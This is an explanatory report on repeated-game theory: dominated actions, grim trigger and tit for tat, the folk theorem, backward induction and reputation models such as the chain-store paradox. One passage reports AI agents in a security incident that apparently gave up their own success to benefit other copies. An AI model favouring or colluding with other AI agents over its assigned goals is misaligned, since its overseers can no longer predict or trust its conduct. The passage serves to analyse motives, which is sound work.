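# Repeated-game incentives and the interpretation of choices that look irrational

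## A dominated choice and the game around it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Textbooks usually begin with a single encounter, but neighbours, shopkeepers, rival firms and AI agents on a shared platform tend to meet again and remember what happened, so a choice that leaves them worse off now can benefit them later. Someone who sees only that choice may take it for kindness, a mistake or, if a machine made it, a sign that its designers gave it the wrong goal. Economists have tried for decades to tell such explanations apart in human subjects, and researchers who study AI agents now face the same problem.

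The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will do. With the numbers used here, the points are as follows, the player's own first:

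| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names: the temptation T = 5 for defecting alone, the reward R = 3 for joint cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for joint defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

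Suppose an observer watches one round and sees the player cooperate. If the partner also cooperated, the player got 3 but could have got 5 by defecting. If the partner defected, the player got 0 but could have got 1. Defecting gives a higher payoff in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation.

Defecting earns more than cooperating, however likely the partner is to cooperate. If the partner cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p points on average, and cooperating earns 3p. The difference, 1 + p, is always at least one point, and it grows as the player becomes more confident that the partner will cooperate. But the same reasoning applies to the partner, and two players who both follow it end with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

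People still cooperate. In *Prisoner's dilemma*, an undated demonstration that used exactly these points, 28 people each played one round with a randomly chosen partner, and 53.6% cooperated. The group is far too small to establish a rate, but cooperation is clearly not a rare exception.

### What dominance covers

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation among language models, defines dominance formally. Action a strictly dominates action a′ for player i if uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) for every a₋ᵢ, where uᵢ is the player's payoff and a₋ᵢ is the other players' actions. Action a weakly dominates a′ if it never gives the player a lower payoff than a′ and gives a higher one in at least one case.

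Raising S from 0 to 1 in the table makes cooperation weakly rather than strictly dominated. Cooperating then earns the same as defecting if the other player defects, but still earns 2 points less if the other player cooperates.

The traveler's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues also use, includes a weakly dominated choice. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower of the two prices, except that $2 passes from whoever named the higher price to whoever named the lower. Naming $4 weakly dominates naming $5 because it does equally well if the partner names $2 or $3, and better if the partner names $4 or $5. But both choices earn nothing against a partner who names $2, so if the player feels sure of facing such a partner, an observer should infer little from a choice of $5 over $4. A strictly dominated action is more interesting to observe because it earns less than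 some alternative whatever the partner does.

Many acts that look like sacrifices are not dominated. In the trust game in the same collection, the first player can invest or hold back, and the second can share the returns or keep them. Investing pays the first player 10 if the partner shares and 0 if not; holding back pays 6 or 4. Investing is therefore the better choice against a partner who shares. Keeping the returns always pays the partner more, and investing becomes dominated only once the investor rules out sharing for that reason. An investor who ends with 0 may simply have been too optimistic about the partner, even if the choice looks foolish afterwards.

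A filling station that matches the price across the road forgoes profit today, because it could win most of its rival's customers by charging a cent less. But the lower price does not dominate the matching price. If the rival charged far more, either price would win every customer, and the higher one would earn more on each litre. For one action to dominate another, it must do at least as well whatever the others do, not only against what they are doing now.

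### From one encounter to many

Dominance ranks actions under the stated payoffs of a stage game, the single encounter that players go through once or many times. A repeated game is a sequence of stage games in which players can base their actions on what happened before. A player in a repeated game chooses a strategy, which is a complete plan that fixes a move for every history that could arise. Tit for tat, which Axelrod (2000) gives as an example of a reciprocating strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Even a two-round prisoner's dilemma gives each player 32 possible strategies, and a three-round one gives more than two million.

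A dominated action can be part of the best plan for a repeated game. Suppose the game runs for exactly ten rounds and the partner is a program that plays Grim, a strategy that cooperates until the player defects once and then defects for good. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Always cooperating earns 30. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32. A player who wants the most points against this program will therefore make nine moves that are strictly dominated in the stage game.

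Against a partner who always defects, the same plan earns 1 point, while constant defection earns 10. So constant defection does not dominate in the repeated game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no strategy does best against every possible set of opponents. The single round and the repeated game were easy to confuse from the start. When Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not defect in all of their hundred rounds, the mathematician John Nash commented on a draft of the results that this did not imply that defecting would be irrational in a game played once.

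The ten-round example does not explain the partner's behaviour, and a known last round is a separate problem because two clever players can reason backwards from it. Theorists therefore usually leave the number of rounds open. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − δ), which gives ten rounds at δ = 0.9 and two at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0 the game is a single encounter.

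The probability that the game continues can also represent a player's impatience. A player who values each round's points at nine-tenths of the previous round's makes the same calculation as one who faces a one-in-ten chance that the game will stop after each round. Laboratories rely on this equivalence to study endless games with real people, and ending the game at random is the standard method, according to Frechette and Yuksel (2016).

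A player's choices depend on its horizon, which is the number of rounds it believes remain. Whether it has future payoffs to protect depends on whether it expects to meet its partner again, even if that expectation is wrong.

Whether cooperating pays depends on δ, the four payoffs and how the partner responds to a defection. Even when cooperating can pay, the theory doesn't require it. Fréchette and Yuksel point out that when players are patient, cooperation and defection can both be equilibrium actions, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Still, in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many experiments and found that cooperation was more likely where an equilibrium can support it.

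### Points and preferences

All the sums above assume that the player wants points. Strictly speaking, a payoff is a number that represents the player's ranking of outcomes, taking into account everything that matters to the player. The points or money that an experimenter hands out are not necessarily payoffs in this sense.

The difference can change which action is dominant. For a player who cares about the partner's points exactly as much as its own, joint cooperation is worth 6, joint defection 2, and either mixed outcome 5. Cooperating then yields 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator and 5 rather than 2 against a defector, so it is strictly dominant even if the game is played only once. The same is true whenever the player gives the partner's points more than two-thirds of the weight it gives its own.

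The economist Ken Binmore holds roughly that payoffs record what people choose, so a player who cooperates was not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, objects that choices cannot define the payoffs, because a player inside a game never gets to choose among all the outcomes. The cooperator in the table could not pick "5 for me, 0 for the partner" over "3 each", because the outcome also depended on the partner's choice.

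Lehtinen's own position is less tidy but more convincing. When behaviour departs from the prediction, the analyst has to give up at least one of three things: the payoffs in the model, the rule that turned payoffs into a prediction (here, "never play a dominated action"), or the assumption that the players were rational. In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) argues much the same about laboratory reports that people violate game theory. Such experiments have usually rejected a joint hypothesis about preferences, rationality and knowledge, and the theory itself may still be correct.

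### Four explanations for one choice

For the player who cooperated, the candidates are these:

1. **Future incentives.** The player expects cooperation to serve its own ends later, because the partner will return it (reciprocity) or because others will think better of the player (reputation). The motive is instrumental.
2. **A different goal.** The player values the partner's result for its own sake, which is an other-regarding preference, or pursues some other end that the table leaves out. If the player is a machine and its designer did not intend that end, the goal is misaligned.
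3. **A mistake.** The player meant to defect and slipped, or misunderstood the game, or reasoned badly.
4. **The wrong game.** The observer has the payoffs, the rules or the horizon wrong, and the action was never dominated in the game the player was in.

An observer can't tell from an instrumental motive whether the end it serves is good, because a machine with a misaligned goal can cooperate for the sake of later gains just as a well-behaved one can. An other-regarding preference isn't misaligned if the designer wanted it there. Some instrumental motives can lead agents to cooperate even if they never meet again. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, describe agents that help others only because the others share their goals, so resources they give away still advance their own ends.

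Mistakes also come in several kinds. The Cultural Evolution Society gives students the example of someone who means to drive a friend to the airport but writes the wrong date in the calendar and oversleeps. The friend sees a defection that nobody intended. People can also cooperate by mistake. Binmore, quoted by Lehtinen, suggests a less obvious mistake, in which people who cooperate in a single encounter may be following a habit that suits repeated ones. The habit would come from future incentives, but following it would be an error in that encounter. Gintis (2005) describes how a later group of economists stopped attributing similar choices to faulty reasoning and instead modelled people as rational agents who care about other players' payoffs.

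Another explanation is that the observer has the wrong game in mind. Lehtinen discusses Amartya Sen's example of a guest who would take an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last one. An observer who knows nothing of table manners will conclude that the guest's taste for apples is inconsistent. This explanation and the first can both be true. When an observer mistakes round four of a long game for a single encounter, the observer has the wrong game and the player has later rounds to consider.

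Confusing the explanations leads to bad predictions. Suppose a diner leaves a large tip, and a neighbour at the next table concludes that the diner is generous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people tend to tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones, and one explanation is that they expect to return. If that was this diner's reason, the diner will leave a smaller tip at a motorway stop far from home, though the neighbour would expect another large one. If the diner misread the bill, the next tip will be ordinary even at the local restaurant. If the staff live on tips and everyone treats a large tip as part of the price, the neighbour was wrong to see it as a gift.

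Such a misreading can do more harm with AI agents. Perrault and Wilder discuss the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face security incident, some of which appeared to give up their own chances of success to benefit the group. The agents might have valued one another's success for its own sake, but several instrumental explanations also fit, and Perrault and Wilder think the public evidence is unlikely to settle which is right. An agent that helps its copies out of concern for the group should keep helping when their rewards conflict with its own, while one that helps them because they share its goals should stop once their interests diverge. The two motives also need different fixes, because a developer who wants to change the behaviour has to find the part of training that produced the motive.

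## How expected reciprocity makes a dominated action pay

Cooperating now can increase a player's total payoff only if another round is likely enough and the partner's later moves depend on the player's current move, as they do when the partner reciprocates. Against a partner who will always defect or always cooperate, defecting is best at every continuation probability.

### The grim-trigger condition

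The usual starting point is Grim, the unforgiving strategy from the ten-round example, which economists also call grim trigger. Suppose the partner plays Grim and the player knows it.

If the player always cooperates, the partner does too, and the player gets 3 points in every round. The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected total is

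3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If the player defects at once, it gets 5 points in the first round. The partner then defects for good, and the player can do no better than defect as well, for 1 point in each later round. The expected total is

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The same steps with letters in place of numbers give the general condition:

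δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Defecting gains T − R = 2 points now and loses R − P = 2 points in each later round, so cooperating is worthwhile if the player expects at least one more round on average, which is true when δ ≥ 0.5.

The player cannot do better by cooperating for a while and defecting later if δ stays constant. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) explain why in *Facing the Grim Truth*, where people played against a computer that openly followed Grim, with payoffs that also put the threshold at 0.5. As long as nobody has defected, the player faces the same choice and the same prospects in every round, so if cooperating is best in round one, it is still best in round twenty. Once the player has defected, going back to cooperation only swaps 1 point for 0, because a Grim partner defects in every later round.

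These sums use average payoffs, so they assume a player who doesn't mind risk. A cautious player would need a higher δ to cooperate, but Duffy and colleagues calculate that, with their payoffs, only an implausibly strong dislike of risk would make defection the better choice at δ = 0.67.

A threat works only if the partner would carry it out. Grim passes this test when both players use it, because a player who expects permanent defection from the other can do no better than defect too. Game theorists call a set of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player could gain by changing their own strategy after any history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. Two Grim players are in such an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette add in their survey that Grim imposes the harshest possible punishment for a defection, so if it can't keep both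 players cooperating in every round, no other strategy can.

Tit for tat is milder than Grim. It won two computer tournaments described in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the second against entrants who all knew the first one's results. A tit-for-tat player retaliates at once but cooperates again as soon as the partner does, which the partner can exploit. By defecting once and then cooperating, the partner gets 5 points followed by 0, instead of 3 followed by 3, and mutual cooperation then resumes. The partner gains from this if 5 > 3 + 3δ, or δ < 2/3. So at δ = 0.6 a player should cooperate steadily with a Grim partner but not with a tit-for-tat partner.

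Above two-thirds, tit for tat has a different weakness. Suppose both players use it and one of them defects by accident. The other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and from then on they alternate between 5 and 0, averaging about 2.5 points a round. A patient player would do better to ignore the slip and keep collecting 3, so the retaliation isn't fully credible. Grim avoids this problem, but under it a single slip ends cooperation permanently.

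### When the partner's plan is uncertain

At δ = 0.5 or more, two Grim players have no reason to defect. But two players who always defect have no reason to change, whatever δ is, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing later. Both pairs of strategies are equilibria, and a player who doesn't know which strategy the partner will use faces what economists call strategic uncertainty.

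The 0.5 threshold leaves this uncertainty out. The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the formula, since a player who is sure that the partner will start by cooperating need not worry about cooperating alone. Now suppose the player thinks it equally likely that the partner plays Grim or always defects. The possible totals are:

- Playing Grim yields R/(1 − δ) against a Grim partner and S + δP/(1 − δ) against a constant defector.
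- Always defecting yields T + δP/(1 − δ) against a Grim partner and P/(1 − δ) against a constant defector.

With equal odds, Grim is the better choice if its two totals add up to more. The term δP/(1 − δ) appears on both sides and cancels. Multiplying the rest by 1 − δ leaves R + (1 − δ)S ≥ (1 − δ)T + P, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

For the table, this threshold is 3/5, or 0.6. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect expects to earn more by defecting.

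*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) gives the same formula for a population in which half the players use tit for tat and half always defect. Replacing Grim with tit for tat doesn't change the result, because a player using either strategy loses one round to a constant defector and then defects too. Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either of two strategies. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) starts instead from axioms about how players select among equilibria, and also derives a threshold strictly above the standard one.

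Even odds are only a convention, and a player may have better information. Against a constant defector, trying Grim loses exactly one point, P − S, however long the game lasts. Against a Grim partner, cooperating gains more as δ rises. If p is the probability that the partner plays Grim, cooperating is worthwhile when p ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), provided δ is at least 0.5.

| δ | Total from cooperating with a Grim partner | Total from always defecting against a Grim partner | Lowest p at which cooperating pays |
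|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 | none |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 6% |

At δ = 0.9, the player risks one point to gain sixteen, so even someone who thinks that most people defect should cooperate first. At δ = 0.55, the player would have to be about 69% confident of meeting a Grim partner to justify cooperating. Two players with the same payoffs and the same wish for points can therefore act differently in round one because they expect different partners.

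If the sucker's payoff, S, falls from 0 to −5, the threshold for cooperation to be an equilibrium stays at 0.5, but the threshold for it to be risk dominant rises from 0.6 to 0.8. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which cooperation could stay low even among experienced players when it was an equilibrium, and risk dominance did not guarantee cooperation either.

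### The folk theorem

Patient players can maintain many outcomes besides steady cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. In Rasmusen's (1992) summary, an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. Versions of the theorem differ in how they define equilibrium and how they add up an endless series of payoffs.

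The simplest version comes from Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). Let e be an equilibrium of the stage game, and let v = (v₁, …, vₙ) be a list of average payoffs that the n players could get from some pattern of play. If vᵢ > uᵢ(e) for every player i, then for every δ close enough to 1 there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player i averages vᵢ. In the proof, as in Grim, everyone follows the pattern until someone departs from it, and then all play e forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, e is joint defection.

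Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to outcomes in which some players get less than they would in an equilibrium of the single encounter. They measured each player's payoff against the minimax value,

mᵢ = min over a₋ᵢ of [max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)].

This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold player i when player i replies as well as possible. In the table it is 1, because a partner who defects leaves the player a choice between 1 and 0. Average payoffs are (1 − δ) times the discounted sum, which puts them on the same scale as the points in the table. Call v feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoffs in the table's cells. The theorem is then:

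*For every feasible v with vᵢ > mᵢ for all i, there is a δ* < 1 such that, whenever δ* < δ < 1, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player i averages vᵢ.*

This holds for any two-player game with no fixed end in which the players can see each other's past moves. With three or more players, it needs a further condition because it is difficult to get anyone to punish.

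Holding an offender to the minimax value can reduce the punishers' payoffs more than the offender's. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this for two players by having both punish each other for a set number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. If either player deviates from the punishment, it starts again. An observer who saw only one of these rounds might take the punishment for spite, since the punisher could be earning less than another move would earn in that round.

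In larger groups, the others may have to reward the punishers afterwards, which is possible only if the players' payoffs can vary independently enough. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a three-player game in which everyone always gets the same payoff. Nobody can reward a punisher without rewarding the offender equally, so the folk theorem fails. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game yields less than 1/4 on average, although the minimax value is 0.

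Players often see only the results of one another's actions. Two partners in a firm may know that a project failed without knowing which of them neglected it. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that the folk theorem still holds in such games if, roughly, players can use the public results to distinguish statistically between one player's deviation and another's. If a project fails equally often whichever partner slacks, the results don't show whom to punish.

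In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem covers every feasible pair of average payoffs above 1, including some from play that looks nothing like mutual cooperation. For example, two players can take turns, one cooperating while the other defects, for an average of 2.5 points a round each. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now and 5 in the next round, and if it refuses, both defect from then on. Cooperating is at least as good as refusing if 5δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.25. These players can therefore take turns at values of δ too low for steady cooperation. An observer who sees one of them cooperate with a defector may think that it is being exploited.

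The theorem also allows unequal arrangements. One player might cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round, so that they average about 1.5 and 4 points a round, respectively. The disadvantaged player still gets more than the 1 point a round it would get if cooperation broke down, and above δ ≈ 0.84 it has no incentive to defect. Critics say the theorem explains too much because it allows so many outcomes.

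### A known last round

Cooperation becomes much harder to sustain if both players know exactly when the game will end. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in round ten because there are no later rounds to affect. In round nine, both know they will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating can't earn them anything later and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Working from the end to the start in this way is called backward induction.

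In the earlier example, the best plan against a Grim program was to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, because the program did not look ahead. If two players both adopt that plan, each gets 28 points. One who defects in round nine instead gets 30: 24 from the first eight rounds, 5 from the ninth and 1 from the tenth. The other player can foresee this and defect in round nine as well, which gives the first a reason to defect in round eight. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round until both defect throughout, for 10 points each instead of the 30 each would get by always cooperating. Fudenberg and Maskin note that this is the only equilibrium when the horizon is fixed and finite.

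The backward-induction argument against cooperation depends on more than a known last round. Both players must want points and reason correctly. Each must also be sure that the other does, that the other is sure of the same, and so on for as many steps as there are rounds. Even a small doubt about what type of player the partner is can keep cooperation going for most of a long game, because the partner wants to protect its reputation.

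A known end rules out cooperation only if the stage game also has a single equilibrium. Suppose two players play one prisoner's dilemma and then have to agree on a meeting place. Both get 4 if they choose the better place, 1 if they choose the worse one, and 0 if they miss each other. They can plan to meet at the better place if both cooperated in the dilemma and at the worse one otherwise. Defecting then gains 2 points in the dilemma but loses 3 at the meeting, so both cooperate even though they know when the game ends. Meeting at the worse place is a credible punishment because neither player can gain by going elsewhere alone. Benoît and Krishna (1998) use a single model to derive the various folk theorems for finitely and infinitely repeated games from one central result.

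Backward induction starts from a known last round, so it can't begin when the end is unknown. If another round always follows with probability δ, no round is certain to be the last, and the player always has something to lose by defecting. Tewolde and colleagues therefore consider it crucial for rational cooperation that players do not know when the repetition ends. The expected length matters much less than whether the end is known. At δ = 0.9 the game lasts ten rounds on average and cooperation is an equilibrium, but in a game of exactly ten rounds it isn't.

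However, a random end doesn't prevent backward induction if the game has a known maximum length. If it can never go beyond round 100, both players know that round 100 would be the last, and the induction can begin there.

### What an observer should see

If players cooperate because they expect reciprocity, their cooperation should depend on δ. A player who wants only points and understands the game should defect at δ = 0, and should cooperate at a high δ if it thinks enough partners will reciprocate. Cooperation should also depend on the payoffs, since raising R from 3 to 4 lowers the Grim threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. Because players have different beliefs about their partners, cooperation across a group will probably rise gradually with δ rather than jump at one exact value. Dal Bó found in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* that the prospect of further rounds reduced opportunistic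 behaviour in the laboratory, in close agreement with the theory.

A player whose choices respond to δ may still care about the partner. As Duffy and colleagues note, altruism lowers the continuation probability at which cooperation becomes worthwhile. If a player gives the partner's points a quarter of the weight it gives its own, it values joint cooperation at 3.75, lone defection at 5 and joint defection at 1.25. Its threshold against a Grim partner is therefore 1.25/3.75, or one-third. Like a selfish player, it defects in a single encounter and cooperates in a long relationship. The two would choose differently only if δ were between one-third and one-half.

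The player should also punish defection, since otherwise the player gives the partner no incentive to cooperate. After a defection, a Grim player never cooperates with that partner again, while a tit-for-tat player resumes cooperating once the partner does. But when the threat works, nobody defects, so an observer never sees the punishment. A long record of mutual cooperation looks the same whether the players use Grim, use tit for tat or would cooperate unconditionally.

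Cooperation should decline as players approach a known final round. Strict backward induction predicts no cooperation from the start, so a late collapse suggests that players think only a few steps ahead or expect their partners to do so. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette describe such a collapse as a hallmark of finitely repeated games.

In a game with a constant δ, cooperation should not decline this way, because the expected number of remaining rounds is always the same. People sometimes defect late anyway, apparently because they guess that the current round will be the last. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing". Players who do this lose points on average when δ is above the threshold and the partner plays Grim, but they may still be trying to gain points if they wrongly believe that the end is overdue.

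## How reputation makes a costly action pay

Reciprocity depends on dealing with the same partner again. A chain store that starts a price war against a new local shop loses money in that town and may never deal with the shop's owner again. But shopkeepers elsewhere can see the price war and may decide not to compete. The chain then benefits through its reputation, which is what others believe about its type or likely conduct, based on its record.

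### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain with branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival enters, the chain can share the market or fight with low prices. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, write the payoffs in each town with two numbers, a > 1 and b between 0 and 1:

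| | Rival | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival stays out** | 0 | a |
| **Rival enters, chain shares** | b | 0 |
| **Rival enters, chain fights** | b − 1 | −1 |

With a = 2 and b = 0.5, once a rival has entered, the chain loses 1 point if it fights and nothing if it shares the market. If no rival enters, the chain gets 2 points whatever it had planned to do. In any single town, a plan to fight is therefore weakly dominated by a plan to share.

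By backward induction, the chain never fights, even though fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest seems the obvious strategy. The same reasoning ruled out cooperation in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the last town the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it shares, and it then has no reason to fight in any earlier town either. All 20 rivals foresee this and enter, and the chain earns nothing.

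*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) is named for the "disturbing disagreement" between this conclusion and what people would plausibly do. Selten thought that explaining human behaviour would take a theory of limited rationality. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1981) points out an even odder consequence. If the chain has fought all 19 rivals so far, the twentieth still expects it to share, because every rival was certain of the chain's payoffs from the start and fighting cannot change that.

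### A small doubt about the chain

Both pairs of economists solved the paradox by making the rivals slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the rivals initially assign a small probability μ to the chain being "strong", meaning that it gains from fighting. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the payoffs in the table. (Kreps and Wilson write δ for this probability, but this report uses δ for the continuation probability.) They number the towns backwards, so at town n there are n markets left, including that one.

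A rival that enters gets b if the chain shares the market and b − 1 if it fights, so the rival gains by entering only if the probability of a fight is below b. In town 1, the last town, only a strong chain fights, so the rival enters if μ, the probability that the chain is strong, is below b.

In town 2, a weak chain may fight to pass for a strong one. If it always fought, the last rival would learn nothing from a fight and, with μ below b, would enter anyway. But if a weak chain never fought, a single fight would convince the last rival that the chain was strong, so fighting would be well worth the cost. In equilibrium, therefore, the weak chain fights with the probability at which a fight raises the last rival's belief that the chain is strong to exactly b, where entering and staying out are equally good for the rival.

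By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is the old belief divided by the probability of a fight. For the new belief to be b, the probability of a fight in town 2 must be μ/b. The rival there enters only if μ/b < b, or μ < b². The same step gives b³ in town 3, and in general:

*The rival in town n stays out if μ > bⁿ and enters if μ < bⁿ.*

With b = 0.5 and μ = 0.01, a rival enters with six towns left, because 0.5⁶ (about 0.016) is greater than μ, but stays out with seven left, because 0.5⁷ (about 0.008) is less than μ. So no rival enters any of the first 14 towns, and a weak chain collects 28 points. The next rival enters, and a weak chain fights with a probability of about 31%. If it shares, every later rival enters too. If it fights, the rivals' belief that it is strong rises to about 3%, and the following rival may enter or stay out.

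The doubt can be much smaller than this. At μ = 0.001, rivals stay out while ten or more towns remain, and each further tenfold cut in μ raises that threshold by only three or four towns. For any positive μ, the chain earns close to 2 points a town on average if the row of towns is long enough, whereas it earns nothing if μ is zero.

Fighting also makes sense only if the chain values later towns enough. It loses 1 point now and can gain at most a points in each later town, so fighting can be worthwhile only if aδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/(1 + a). With a = 2, the threshold is one-third. Kreps and Wilson find that a weak chain with δ below the threshold gives in to the first rival who enters.

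In another version, the chain and the rival move at the same time, and the weak chain's aggressive move is strictly dominated. The weak chain still makes that move until the last few towns.

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, rivals suspect that the chain may be following a fixed rule of always fighting. They might think it is playing a larger game that they can't see, has bound itself in advance, or has managers who don't reason like game theorists. The chain will bear higher costs to build a reputation when it has more markets left to protect and when it discounts the future less.

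A chain may fight even when all its rivals know that it is weak, as long as it isn't sure that they know. In an example by Milgrom and Roberts with two towns, the chain loses 0.2 points in a town if it fights, gets 0 if it shares, and gets 1 if it has the town to itself. A rival gets 0.8 if it stays out. If it enters, it gets 1 if the chain shares and 0 if the chain fights. The chain thinks there is an even chance that the second rival knows it is weak. If the second rival doesn't know, it thinks the chain is equally likely to be weak or to be one that always fights.

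If the chain shares in the first town, the second rival will certainly enter and the chain will earn nothing. If it fights, an uninformed second rival will stay out, because entering would bring only 0.5 on average. The chain therefore expects −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 points from fighting. The first rival can work this out, so it stays out even if both rivals know that the chain would earn more in that town by sharing.

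A firm finds it harder to exploit its reputation when its rival has one too. Kreps and Wilson describe a chain facing a single rival that can enter the same market repeatedly and may be the type that profits from entering even if the chain fights. Each firm then holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. An observer of this price war could see both firms taking losses for some time that neither would accept in a single encounter.

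Kreps and Wilson acknowledged a weakness in this approach. They suspected that an analyst could get almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt, and wrote of that choice that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this".

### Cooperation before a known last round

The same idea can sustain cooperation when both players know which round is the last. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) describes a game in which the first player thinks there is a small chance μ that the second can only play tit for tat. A second player who is in fact free to choose will normally want to hide this, because once both players know it, they will defect in every remaining round.

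The first player could play Grim. With the points used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), this plan earns 2 points a round more than joint defection if the partner plays tit for tat, and loses at most 1 point in total if the partner doesn't. If μ is the probability that the partner plays tit for tat, the plan gains at least 2μn − 1 points on average over n rounds. With a 10% chance of tit for tat and 100 rounds to go, the average gain is at least 19 points.

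The second player gains from the first player's hopes, so it imitates tit for tat. Kreps and colleagues prove that it does so with certainty while more than a fixed number of rounds remain. For these points, the number is 6/μ + 2, or 62 if μ is 10%, however long the game is. A game of 1,000 rounds therefore has at least 938 in which the second player certainly follows tit for tat. The first player might still defect now and then, but the proof limits how often. In any equilibrium that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other, both cooperate until about 63 rounds remain.

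These limits are far from exact. In one example, Kreps and colleagues assume that the partner is certain to play tit for tat. The first player should then defect only in the last round, but their formula allows defection in any of the last ten.

Some doubts about a player's payoffs don't help sustain cooperation. Suppose the first player suspects that the second enjoys joint cooperation more than exploiting a cooperator, while both know that the first has the ordinary payoffs. The first player will still defect in the last round, and so will the second, who enjoys cooperating only when it is mutual. Cooperation then unravels from the end as before. Kreps and colleagues show that doubt about only one player's payoffs in the single encounter can't prevent this. If each player suspects that the other enjoys joint cooperation, they can cooperate until near the end, but they can also defect throughout.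 Only the chance of a partner who *responds* to what the other player did gives a selfish player a firm reason to cooperate.

Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict play well. Besides doubt about the partner, a very slight departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible, according to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*.

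### How long others can go on doubting

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) studied a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived opponents. They proved that if there is some chance the long-lived player is a type that always takes the action it would most like to commit to, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient player earns nearly as much as if it had made that commitment.

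Each morning a baker chooses good or cheap flour while new customers decide whether to come. An inspector publishes the choice every evening. If the customers come, the baker earns 2 with good flour and 3 with cheap flour. If they stay away, the baker earns −1 with good flour and 0 with cheap flour. Cheap flour earns 1 more either way, so good flour is strictly dominated. Customers come only if they think the baker is more likely than not to use good flour. In a single encounter, the baker uses cheap flour, nobody comes, and the baker earns 0.

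Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the baker always uses good flour. Each time they read that the flour was good, they divide this probability by the chance they had given to good flour that morning. If they had thought good flour no more likely than cheap flour, the probability at least doubles. It can double at most six times, from 1% to 64%, because a seventh doubling would take it above 100%. So if the baker uses good flour every day, customers will doubt it enough to stay away on at most six days.

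Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general formula. Let π be the cutoff below which the short-lived players may fail to respond as the lasting player wants. The number of periods in which their expectation is at or below π is at most

ln μ / ln π.

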